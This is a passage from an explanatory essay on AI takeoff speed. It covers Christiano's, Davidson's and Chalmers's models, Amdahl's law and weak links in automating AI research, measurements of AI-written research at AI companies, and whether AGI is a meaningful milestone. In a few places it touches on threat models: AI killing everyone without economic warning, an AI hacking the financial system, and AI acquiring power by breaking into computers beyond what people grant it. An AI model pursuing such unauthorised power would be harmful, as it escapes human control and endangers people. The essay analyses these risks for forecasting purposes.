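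Christiano's definition doesn't refer to intelligence or a human level, but something like a human-level threshold can still appear in the results, as an example in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. Suppose that AI can substitute for people at any kind of work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The table below holds human output at 100 for simplicity.

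| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 |

Total output first doubles within a year between years 0 and 1. It almost doubles in the four years before that, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so this takeoff is just slow enough to pass Christiano's test. AI output triples every year throughout, with no change in its growth rate when it reaches the level of human output in year 0. The one-year doubling begins then only because AI has become half of the total.

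The turning point comes earlier when AI output grows faster. If AI output rises tenfold each year and people produce 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only 12.5, and total output goes from 112.5 to 225. Ignoring ordinary growth, total output had risen by only about an eighth in the previous four years, so this takeoff is fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* concludes that when AI replaces human work in this way, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a threefold increase in AI output per year.

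Christiano expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI will transform the world before very powerful AI exists. Developers try to make AI as useful as possible at every stage. By the time someone builds a system that could redesign computer chips, for example, slightly weaker systems should already be helping engineers redesign them.

Christiano uses the same idea to answer the argument from chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a fairly small change in what it favoured could produce a large gain. AI developers are already aiming for useful abilities, so they have less reason to expect a similar jump. When a reader of his post asked about the mathematician John von Neumann, who was far better at science than other people but had a brain of about the same size, Christiano admitted that his reply applies less strongly to differences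 between people, because evolution came closer to favouring technological ability in humans.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that world output would give any warning. He can imagine the economy growing by 5% a year until the day AI kills everyone. Davidson has a milder worry, that AI abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks delay most of the effect on output. So the definition avoids the problems of ranking minds, but world output only measures how much AI has changed the economy, and could miss a very capable machine that nobody had yet put to work.

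### Davidson's compute gap

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organizations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power for AI to replace everyone doing those tasks. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth around $10 trillion a year. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and at 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

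The distance between these two points is what he calls the effective FLOP gap. (FLOP are floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that computers perform in training.) Effective compute counts both the amount of computing used to train a system and the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

If better algorithms make each operation twice as useful, effective compute doubles even though the hardware is the same. The gap is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks, divided by the amount needed to train AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000, or four factors of ten, but he considers anything from one to eight factors of ten plausible.

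He then works out how fast developers would cross the gap.

| Method | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate without help from AI: four factors of ten, at half a factor a year | 8 years |
| Fuller model of human investment, still without help from AI | 12 years |
| The same model, with AI gradually automating research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median when the uncertain inputs vary | 3 years |

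The median in the last row comes from running the model many times with different inputs. In a tenth of the runs, takeoff took less than about ten months, and in another tenth it took more than 12.5 years. The fall from 12 years to 5 comes from AI helping with the work. AI takes over a growing share of tasks throughout, so progress gets faster even before a crossover.

The size of the gap depends on the spread of crossing points described in section 6, measured in effective compute. Someone who believes that AI is very jagged can therefore use Davidson's model with a larger gap. If the gap is eight factors of ten instead of four, the simple estimate becomes 16 years.

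Effective compute is a single scale, but it ranks training efforts, not minds. Davidson says the AI at the end of the process could be one general system or many narrow ones working together, and that the second probably fits his model better. The model does not require ranking a medical AI above or below a legal one.

The model assumes that AI will be able to do every cognitive task given enough effective compute, which could be wrong if tasks require different kinds of ability. It treats software and computing as the inputs to AI and leaves out data and training environments. Toner's colleague who manages a centre's finances, for example, relies on knowledge that nobody has written down. If AI can learn such a job only by doing it for months, multiplying the compute by 10,000 may not help much. A critic could accept all of Davidson's growth rates and still think that the last 10% of tasks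 require abilities his scale doesn't measure.

His main calculation ends at human-level performance, when AI can do every cognitive task as well as a professional. He also estimates what happens afterwards, though this was not his focus, and expects superintelligence in less than a year. Software was already doubling in quality about once a year, and AI that could do all the research would increase the effort going into it more than tenfold. If progress rose in step with effort, ten times the effort would bring ten doublings a year, a factor of about 1,000, though diminishing returns would reduce that. The estimate also needs a link from better software to being far better than people at nearly everything, and counting automated tasks can't provide one. He also says his framework can't predict when AI will be superhuman at persuasion.

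### Milestones in AI research

More recent models set the threshold at the ability to automate AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might create dramatically more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. These systems wouldn't need to be good at anything else. Progress would accelerate if AI software improved faster than the research effort needed to improve it grew, and would fade if software improved more slowly. In the faster case, each round of improvement would add more research capacity than the next round required.

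In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) identify how much AI is speeding up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Half is well short of full automation, so it would work as an early warning.

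The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a chain of milestones. The first is an automated coder, which can replace all the programmers in a leading AI project. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can replace the researchers as well. The third is an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is a superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, the scenario the group published in April 2025, superhuman coding arrives in March 2027, superhuman AI research in August and superintelligence in December.

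The group's forecasters have since put their central estimates later than the scenario's dates. When they checked its 2025 predictions against events, they found that measured progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the coding milestone would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, around March 2028. This is only a rough guide, because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, and early delays would also delay the speed-up.

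The first two milestones require no general scale. One could test an automated coder by checking whether a company still needed its programmers. Matching the top experts at virtually all tasks is a form of dominance, with the usual vagueness about which tasks count. Superintelligence is harder to specify because the group defines it by a distance. At virtually all cognitive tasks, the machine must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

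Applying that definition requires a unit for each task. Suppose a median professional takes ten hours to do a job and the best takes five. If the gap is measured in hours, it is five hours, and a machine that beat the best professional by twice that gap would have to finish in minus five hours. If the gap is measured as a ratio, the best professional is twice as fast as the median, and doubling the gap on a logarithmic scale means being four times as fast as the best, or finishing in an hour and a quarter. The ratio makes sense, but somebody has to choose it, and tasks such as persuasion or strategy may have no obvious unit.

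### Chalmers's argument without general intelligence

Chalmers had already shown in 2010 how to argue without a general scale of intelligence. His argument, introduced in section 1, uses a capacity *G*, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, and a capacity *H* that people care about. The formal version requires different things of *G* and *H*.

*G* has to *strictly track* the ability to create systems with *G*. A system with twice as much *G* as another must be able to create systems with at least twice as much *G* as the other can. *G* only has to *loosely track* *H*, meaning that *H* will exceed any given level once *G* is high enough. For example, if a worthwhile increase in *H* needs a thousandfold increase in *G*, and *G* grows by 10% per generation, that takes 73 generations.

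Loose tracking is easy to satisfy, but it allows slower growth than the word "explosion" suggests. Suppose that *H* is scientific ability and gains one point each time *G* becomes ten times as large. *H* will eventually pass any level, as Chalmers's conclusion requires. But if *G* grows by 10% per generation, *H* gains a point only about every 24 generations, so its growth is linear even though *G* grows exponentially. The claim that science will explode along with programming requires a stronger connection between them.

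Chalmers argues that the correlation between *G* and *H* need hold only within one type of system, so it doesn't matter if it fails for brains or for other kinds of AI. He adds that an AI with a lot of *G* need not have *H* itself if it can create systems that do. For example, a brilliant designer may be no happier than anyone else but might be able to design happy systems. Similarly, an AI that was excellent at programming but very bad at chemistry might build a chemistry program. This answers some arguments from jaggedness well, because unevenness in one machine matters less if that machine can make specialists. It is a weaker answer where a specialist would need experiments or data that programming skill can't replace.

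The threshold in this argument is the point where δ, the factor by which each builder can multiply its own *G*, passes 1. It isn't a level of intelligence. If δ stays at 0.9, the tenth generation has about 35% of the original *G*. A small increase in δ from just below 1 to just above it turns decline into exponential growth. Chalmers thinks humans have probably passed this point for abilities such as programming, but if he is wrong, no explosion could start from us.

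Using ratios raises the problem of units again. A claim that one system has 10% more programming ability than another requires a measure for which 10% means something, such as the number of working programs a system can write in a day. Choosing a measure of programming is far easier than choosing one for every mind, but progress could still be accelerating on one measure of programming and not on another.

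Chalmers expects other obstacles to an intelligence explosion to be more serious. People might decide not to build the systems it requires, or AI systems might not want to create their successors. A disaster or a shortage of resources could also stop the process. Any of these could prevent an explosion even if every mind had an exact place on one scale.

### Which models need the scale

If the linear model is false, the first version of Chalmers's argument fails as he wrote it. It defines AI+ and AI++ by how intelligent they are compared with people, and without a common scale there is no general way to make that comparison. Bostrom's equation also fails if *I* means intelligence in general. The inference that AI must pass quickly from the village idiot to Einstein fails too, because it relies on the two being close together on the scale. AI might still progress that quickly in mathematics,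 for example, but showing this would require evidence from mathematics.

Chalmers repaired his argument by replacing intelligence with particular capacities. Benthall's suggestion does the same for Bostrom, whose equation can describe the ability to do AI research as well as it describes anything else. The AI Futures Project would have to restate only the last step of its chain, separately for each task and with a unit of measurement for each. Davidson doesn't need to rank minds, but he does need effective compute to be enough to automate the last and most difficult tasks. If it isn't, his model would need additional inputs, such as data or time spent on the job.

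Hanson and Christiano never relied on a single scale of intelligence, and neither does Forethought's argument about AI development. Yudkowsky often drew such a scale, but his case for foom depends more on how widely an insight applies and how far one project can get ahead. Those are separate empirical questions, and he could be wrong about either even if intelligence did fall on a single scale.

The threshold model is easier to defend than the linear model, but mostly for thresholds other than the human level. A sharp change could come when δ passes 1 or when AI research no longer needs people. The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticizes the growth assumptions behind the singularity hypothesis, describes the singularity as a discontinuity in human history, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. Such a discontinuity could occur even if every measure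 of AI ability rose smoothly, for example if AI gradually became good enough at research and strategy for its decisions to matter more than ours.

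## What uneven automation does to an intelligence explosion

If AI can do most but not all of AI research, people have to do the rest at human speed. Those remaining tasks could delay an intelligence explosion for years. They could also make it more abrupt when it comes, because by the time AI can do the last of them, it may be many times faster than people at all the others.

### The last few tasks

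Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

- *f* is the share of the work that AI automates, measured by the time it used to take.
- *s* is how many times faster AI does that share.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of that work 50 times as fast. AI needs 1.6 days for its share, and people still need 20 days for theirs. The project now takes 21.6 days, so it goes 4.6 times as fast.

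| Share automated | Speed-up if AI is 50 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 2.9 |
| 100% | 50 | 3.0 |

If AI works 50 times as fast as human researchers, automating the first half of the work only doubles the speed of research, but automating the last 5% more than triples it. Research could therefore speed up abruptly even if automation advanced at a steady rate. If AI took over another tenth of the work each year, research would go about twice as fast after five years, 8.5 times as fast after nine and 50 times as fast after ten.

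This brings back a threshold, but at full automation of research instead of at human-level intelligence. How sharp it is depends on *s*. If AI is only three times as fast as people, automating the last 5% adds just 10% to the overall speed. An AI that reached the human level at every research task in the same month, and was only slightly faster than people, would cause no jump. A very uneven AI might master most tasks years before the last few and have time to become extremely fast at the ones it had mastered, so its unevenness would cause both the long delay and the steep rise at the end.

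The steepness also depends on how AI takes over the last tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti point out that a firm normally switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gain comes afterwards, they explain, because machines improve faster than people do.

In the example, research goes 8.5 times as fast while people still do the last tenth of the work. If AI takes over that tenth at human speed, research doesn't immediately get faster. If AI's speed at those tasks then doubles every four months, the overall speedup rises from 8.5 to about 33 times within a year, which is quick but still gradual. But if AI had long been 50 times as fast as people at those tasks and too unreliable to use, like the early aeroplanes in section 6, the overall speedup would jump from 8.5 to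 50 times as soon as AI became reliable.

### Substitution and weak links

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. Researchers can often change the mix. If AI makes experiments very cheap to set up, a team might run a thousand of them instead of thinking hard about which ten to run. Economists describe how well one kind of work can replace another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

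*Y* = (*a*₁*Y*₁^*r* + *a*₂*Y*₂^*r* + …)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (ε − 1)/ε

- *Y* is total output.
- *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task that get done.
- *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the weights of the tasks.
- ε is the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when tasks can more easily replace one another.

This is the same kind of average Fourati applied to AGI scores (section 2). If ε is 1 or more, making even one task infinitely productive makes total output infinite. If ε is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite as long as any task is scarce. As ε approaches zero, output depends only on the scarcest task. Amdahl's law has the same form as the ε = 0.5 case.

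Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks weak links. In their model, if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *c* of all costs, and everything else stayed the same, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − *c*))^(ε/(1 − ε)).

| Tasks with infinite productivity | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
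| Cognitive work, a third of the economy | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main estimate of ε. At that value, infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. In the bottom row, where 5% of the economy is still unautomated, output under the weak-links formula could be about four times as large or thousands of times as large, depending on ε.

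To support their emphasis on weak links, they argue that most past productivity growth came from extending machines to more tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they estimate, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, even though machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did.

The evidence for this is weaker than the precise percentage suggests. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate what share of each task machines did in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines over people in yearly productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 for business as a whole.

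They then simulate a future in which machines also take over producing ideas, so more automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have across American business. Economic growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth is above 6% by 2030 and close to 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

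Infinite income is impossible, so a model that reaches it shows only that something outside the model would have to stop the growth. How long the model takes to get there is more informative. A simpler equation with the same initial growth and feedback strength reaches infinity in 23 years, while the full model takes about 40 because the weak links have to be removed first.

In the slower version, Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. The first ends in an explosion and the second in growth of about 0.5% a year, but the two are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If Jones and Tonetti are right, economic growth during that time won't show whether the last tasks can be automated.

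Weak links may slow AI's benefits more than its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that damaging one link can break a chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software could do little for an economy that also needs nurses and electricians, but someone could use it to hack the financial system.

Other economists doubt that weak links would hold growth back so much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that even if regulation or a preference for human workers kept large parts of the economy unautomated, output could still rise enormously before the bottlenecks stopped it. The bottom row of the table supports this if ε is at least 0.5. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues also built a growth model in which an explosion is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two sides use similar mathematics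 and disagree mainly about how easily tasks can replace one another and how quickly people will automate the remaining ones.

### AI that is good only at AI research

An explosion in AI capability could happen before the whole economy is automated. Jones and Tonetti give running a kindergarten as an example of work that people will probably do for decades, but improving a training algorithm doesn't require automating that work.

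*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into better algorithms, so an acceleration could start without general ability, as in Chalmers's argument from a self-amplifying capacity *G*. The model connects that argument to measurable quantities.

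They think an acceleration limited to narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than a general one. It would probably be strongest where a computer can check the results, as in software, games and much of mathematics. Broad capabilities could lag because there isn't enough suitable training data. But a narrow system might discover how to make models learn quickly from a few examples on the job, which would help with almost everything.

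This is a good answer to the claim that an explosion requires human-level general intelligence, but a weaker one to the argument from weak links, because AI research has weak links too. Suppose that training a model requires two procedures, each of which uses half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 50 times as efficient. Training then needs 51% of the original computing power, so it becomes only about twice as efficient, as in Amdahl's law. Further improvements to the same procedure bring almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a procedure approaches its natural limit. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's full capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double its efficiency.

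Two other possible weak links are human judgement and computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If researchers can replace experiments with more careful thought, a large supply of AI researchers could greatly speed up research. If they can't, the AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for results. An attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing was inconclusive, so nobody knows the value of ε for AI research, which is the one that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

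OpenAI's researchers easily substituted work on other models when the company restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power devoted to Astra in the workloads it analysed fell by 59% within a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of that decline. These figures don't show whether the other work was as valuable, or whether the researchers could have managed with fewer chips.

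Genewein and colleagues suggest that recursive improvement would have its largest effects if AI could do all of AI research, but they point out that it can also come in smaller forms. For example, AI may already help select or create training data for the next models. They therefore think a series of major changes may be a better picture of the future than a single step at the human level.

### How much AI research AI already does

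AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

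The value of *f* in Amdahl's law should not be set at 80%, because writing code is only part of research. If coding took up a fifth of researchers' time (an invented figure) and AI did 80% of it instantly, research would go only about 1.2 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, because people can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. The company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

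In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its agents, programs that work through a task on their own, ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. A day that an agent spends on a dead end still counts toward the total.

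OpenAI gives more direct evidence of the limits. A human had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks, with computing power as another constraint.

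### Easy gains and hard ones

Some of the most impressive results come from tasks with a clear score. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These figures measure the speed of the finished program, not the speed of research, so 52 isn't a value for *s*.

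A test by METR produced a very different result on similar work. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made 82 improvements, which together sped up training 33-fold. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. The AI models made only small contributions, starting from a version that people had already highly optimized and with up to $10,000 to spend on computing.

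The different starting points probably explain much of the gap. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly takes the low-hanging fruit, so it looks far better than a person on a fresh tree but may find little on a tree that people have already picked. A faster robot would clear the low branches sooner without reaching any higher. To sustain the loop of AI improving AI, AI has to find harder improvements as well as find the easy ones faster.

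Choosing what to work on may be one of the harder parts of research to automate. Anthropic tested this by collecting 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asking Claude models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Since Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than its researchers. The increase is some evidence that Claude models' judgement is improving, although the judge was also Claude.

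In a different experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 total hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Amdahl's law leaves out these limits because it assumes that the work AI finishes is good enough to use. If AI lacks judgement, it could do nearly all the work on a project and still produce nothing useful.

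### How strong the feedback is

Full automation would not guarantee an explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask a more specific question. Would AI progress keep speeding up if companies stopped adding staff and computing power? They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and derive a condition for it:

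(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

1. The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both roughly triple each year, which gives a return of 1.
2. The effect of capability on research is the proportional increase in research effort when a model gains one point on Epoch's index. They have almost no direct evidence for this number.
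3. The effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5. On this estimate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The condition holds if the second number is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15%. An extra index point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which take about 15% more research effort to find when the return is 1. If the extra point increases research effort by more than that, each improvement adds more effort than the next one requires. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15% compared with Opus 4.7.

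To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude had gained 16 index points by Opus 4.8. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the typical respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

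Progress can speed up even if the condition isn't met. At 9% per point, each round of improvement supplies more than half the effort the next one needs. In the same model, this feedback would eventually make progress a little more than twice as fast as it would be with staff and computing power alone. But the extra speed would last only as long as companies kept adding staff and computers.

The gap between 9% and 15% is also less certain than it looks. The table below applies their formula to different assumptions. Their paper lists the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress and reports a separate METR survey in which technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

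| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation | 15% | 9% |
| AI doubled output instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

Two of the four rows meet the condition. Whether the third does depends on how one measures algorithmic progress, and published estimates vary widely. The fourth is extreme, but Amdahl's law gives a reason to take it seriously, because automating later tasks brings larger gains than automating earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect per point has been rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

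That growth also makes the condition harder to meet. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while algorithms improve at the old rate, the return to research is lower and each index point has to contribute more. Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be of much use, which would limit what research alone can achieve.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe the calculation as "very loose" and "a first draft". They list several bottlenecks that could stall an acceleration, including data, computing power and experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

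Companies could narrow the uncertainty without revealing how their models work. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A randomized trial in which some research teams used a newer model and others an older one would be best, because it would directly measure how much an extra point of capability contributes to research, the number Cunningham and colleagues know least about.

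## Whether human level is a useful milestone

A milestone is useful if people can tell when they have reached it and if something important follows. Critics of the AGI concept doubt that human-level AI meets either condition. A company could measure exactly how much AI speeds up its research and still not know whether it had built AGI, but that is a problem only if the human level matters in its own right.

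### The case against the milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of AI capability has special significance. They contrast AGI with the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that a nuclear weapon had exploded, and its use helped end the war quickly. Because they see no special level for AI to reach, they think there will be no comparable event to observe. They also expect no immediate effect, so if a company announces that it has built AGI, businesses and governments will have no reason to act differently the next day.

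They argue that the effects of AI depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. A better model changes little until firms build products around it, train staff and reorganize work, and until laws and habits adjust. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. For the same reason, they see little value in a country reaching AGI a few months before its rivals. Knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, and the country that makes better use of them will gain more.

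Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, from power, which is what its surroundings allow it to change. A system may be capable of writing a large program, but people decide whether to give it the power to order materials or direct experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea of a critical level of capability beyond which people cannot stay in control.

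This works well for a system that waits for people to give it tools, but less well for one that can gain access itself. A system that is very good at breaking into computers may acquire power nobody chose to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer such worries by pointing to business incentives for careful oversight, which regulation can strengthen, but those incentives would have to work at every company with a dangerous model.

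They also think that people can recognize AGI only in retrospect. Some definitions refer to a system's impact, such as OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But impact depends on the world as well as the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions refer to a system's inner workings, which are hard to observe. The most common definitions use test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

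Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that it might bring "some discontinuities in impact" even if wider adoption stayed slow. They therefore support early-warning systems for it. But they add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, since AGI and rapid self-improvement could each occur without the other.

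The concession limits what Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion can show. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to reorganize. So they have to rely on other bottlenecks, such as computing power and the slow collection of real-world data, to doubt that the feedback described in section 8 will become explosive.

### How fast firms are adopting AI

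The historical record can support either side. Productivity across American manufacturing took two to four decades to rise after factories first adopted electricity, Sarma and colleagues note, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. The comparison is limited because opening an account is much easier than rebuilding a factory. Sarma and colleagues also cite a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Users' enthusiasm is therefore poor evidence of economic effects, although the trial provides little evidence about the much stronger tools of 2026.

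Newer figures show rapid AI adoption with less visible results. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Among American firms of all sizes, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

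A rise of four points in eight months is six points a year. At that rate, the share would take almost ten more years to reach 80%. It could get there sooner, since adoption often speeds up in the middle, but a firm that uses AI may still use it for very little. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than a sudden transformation, but we can't tell from them whether full adoption will take one decade or three.

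They also don't rule out large gains later. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years reorganizing around a new technology before the benefits show up in the statistics. At first, such a technology can look the same as one that will never matter much. People who expect rapid diffusion add that far more capable AI could help solve its own adoption problems, which data on today's models can't confirm or refute.

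In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Narayanan and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra identify a more specific disagreement. Narayanan thinks AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so while working on real tasks in real organizations, which limits how fast it can learn. Cotra asks what would happen if models became better at transferring what they learn from areas where data is easy to collect.

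The answer makes a big difference. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of job, each takes AI six months to learn on site, and the world can arrange for AI to learn fifty at a time. Learning them all takes ten years. If learning one job also teaches AI nineteen others, fifty jobs are enough and the process takes six months. (The numbers are invented.)

### Definitions that used to coincide

Helen Toner thinks "AGI" was once a useful term but no longer is. Toner explains in a 2026 post that all AI systems were narrow when people began using the term in the early 2000s. "General" therefore pointed to something very different, and it hardly mattered that people had different ideas of what that was. If AI had progressed evenly, from mouse to chimpanzee to human, one system might have met most definitions at about the same time.

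Because AI is much better at some tasks than others, a system can meet one definition of AGI years before another. Toner compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud that looks like a single point from far away. Today's systems are inside the cloud, beyond some definitions and well short of others. Serious people said that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and again in February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

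Conversations about AGI go wrong because people use the term for different things. One person may mean OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilization without people, and a third a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. The confusion can also affect policy. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

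Toner suggests naming the specific change one expects to matter and explaining why. For example, full automation of AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people could cause permanent job losses. AI might also stop needing people for energy, chips or anything else. If it became conscious, we would have to change how we treat it. Each change is a threshold, but none requires a single scale of intelligence, and there is no obvious reason for them to happen at the same time.

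### Claims that AGI has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. They set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence and point out that, in people, it comes in degrees. Their evidence includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad and language models' scientific hypotheses that experiments later supported. They also accuse some sceptics of always predicting that AI will fail at tasks just beyond those it has already managed.

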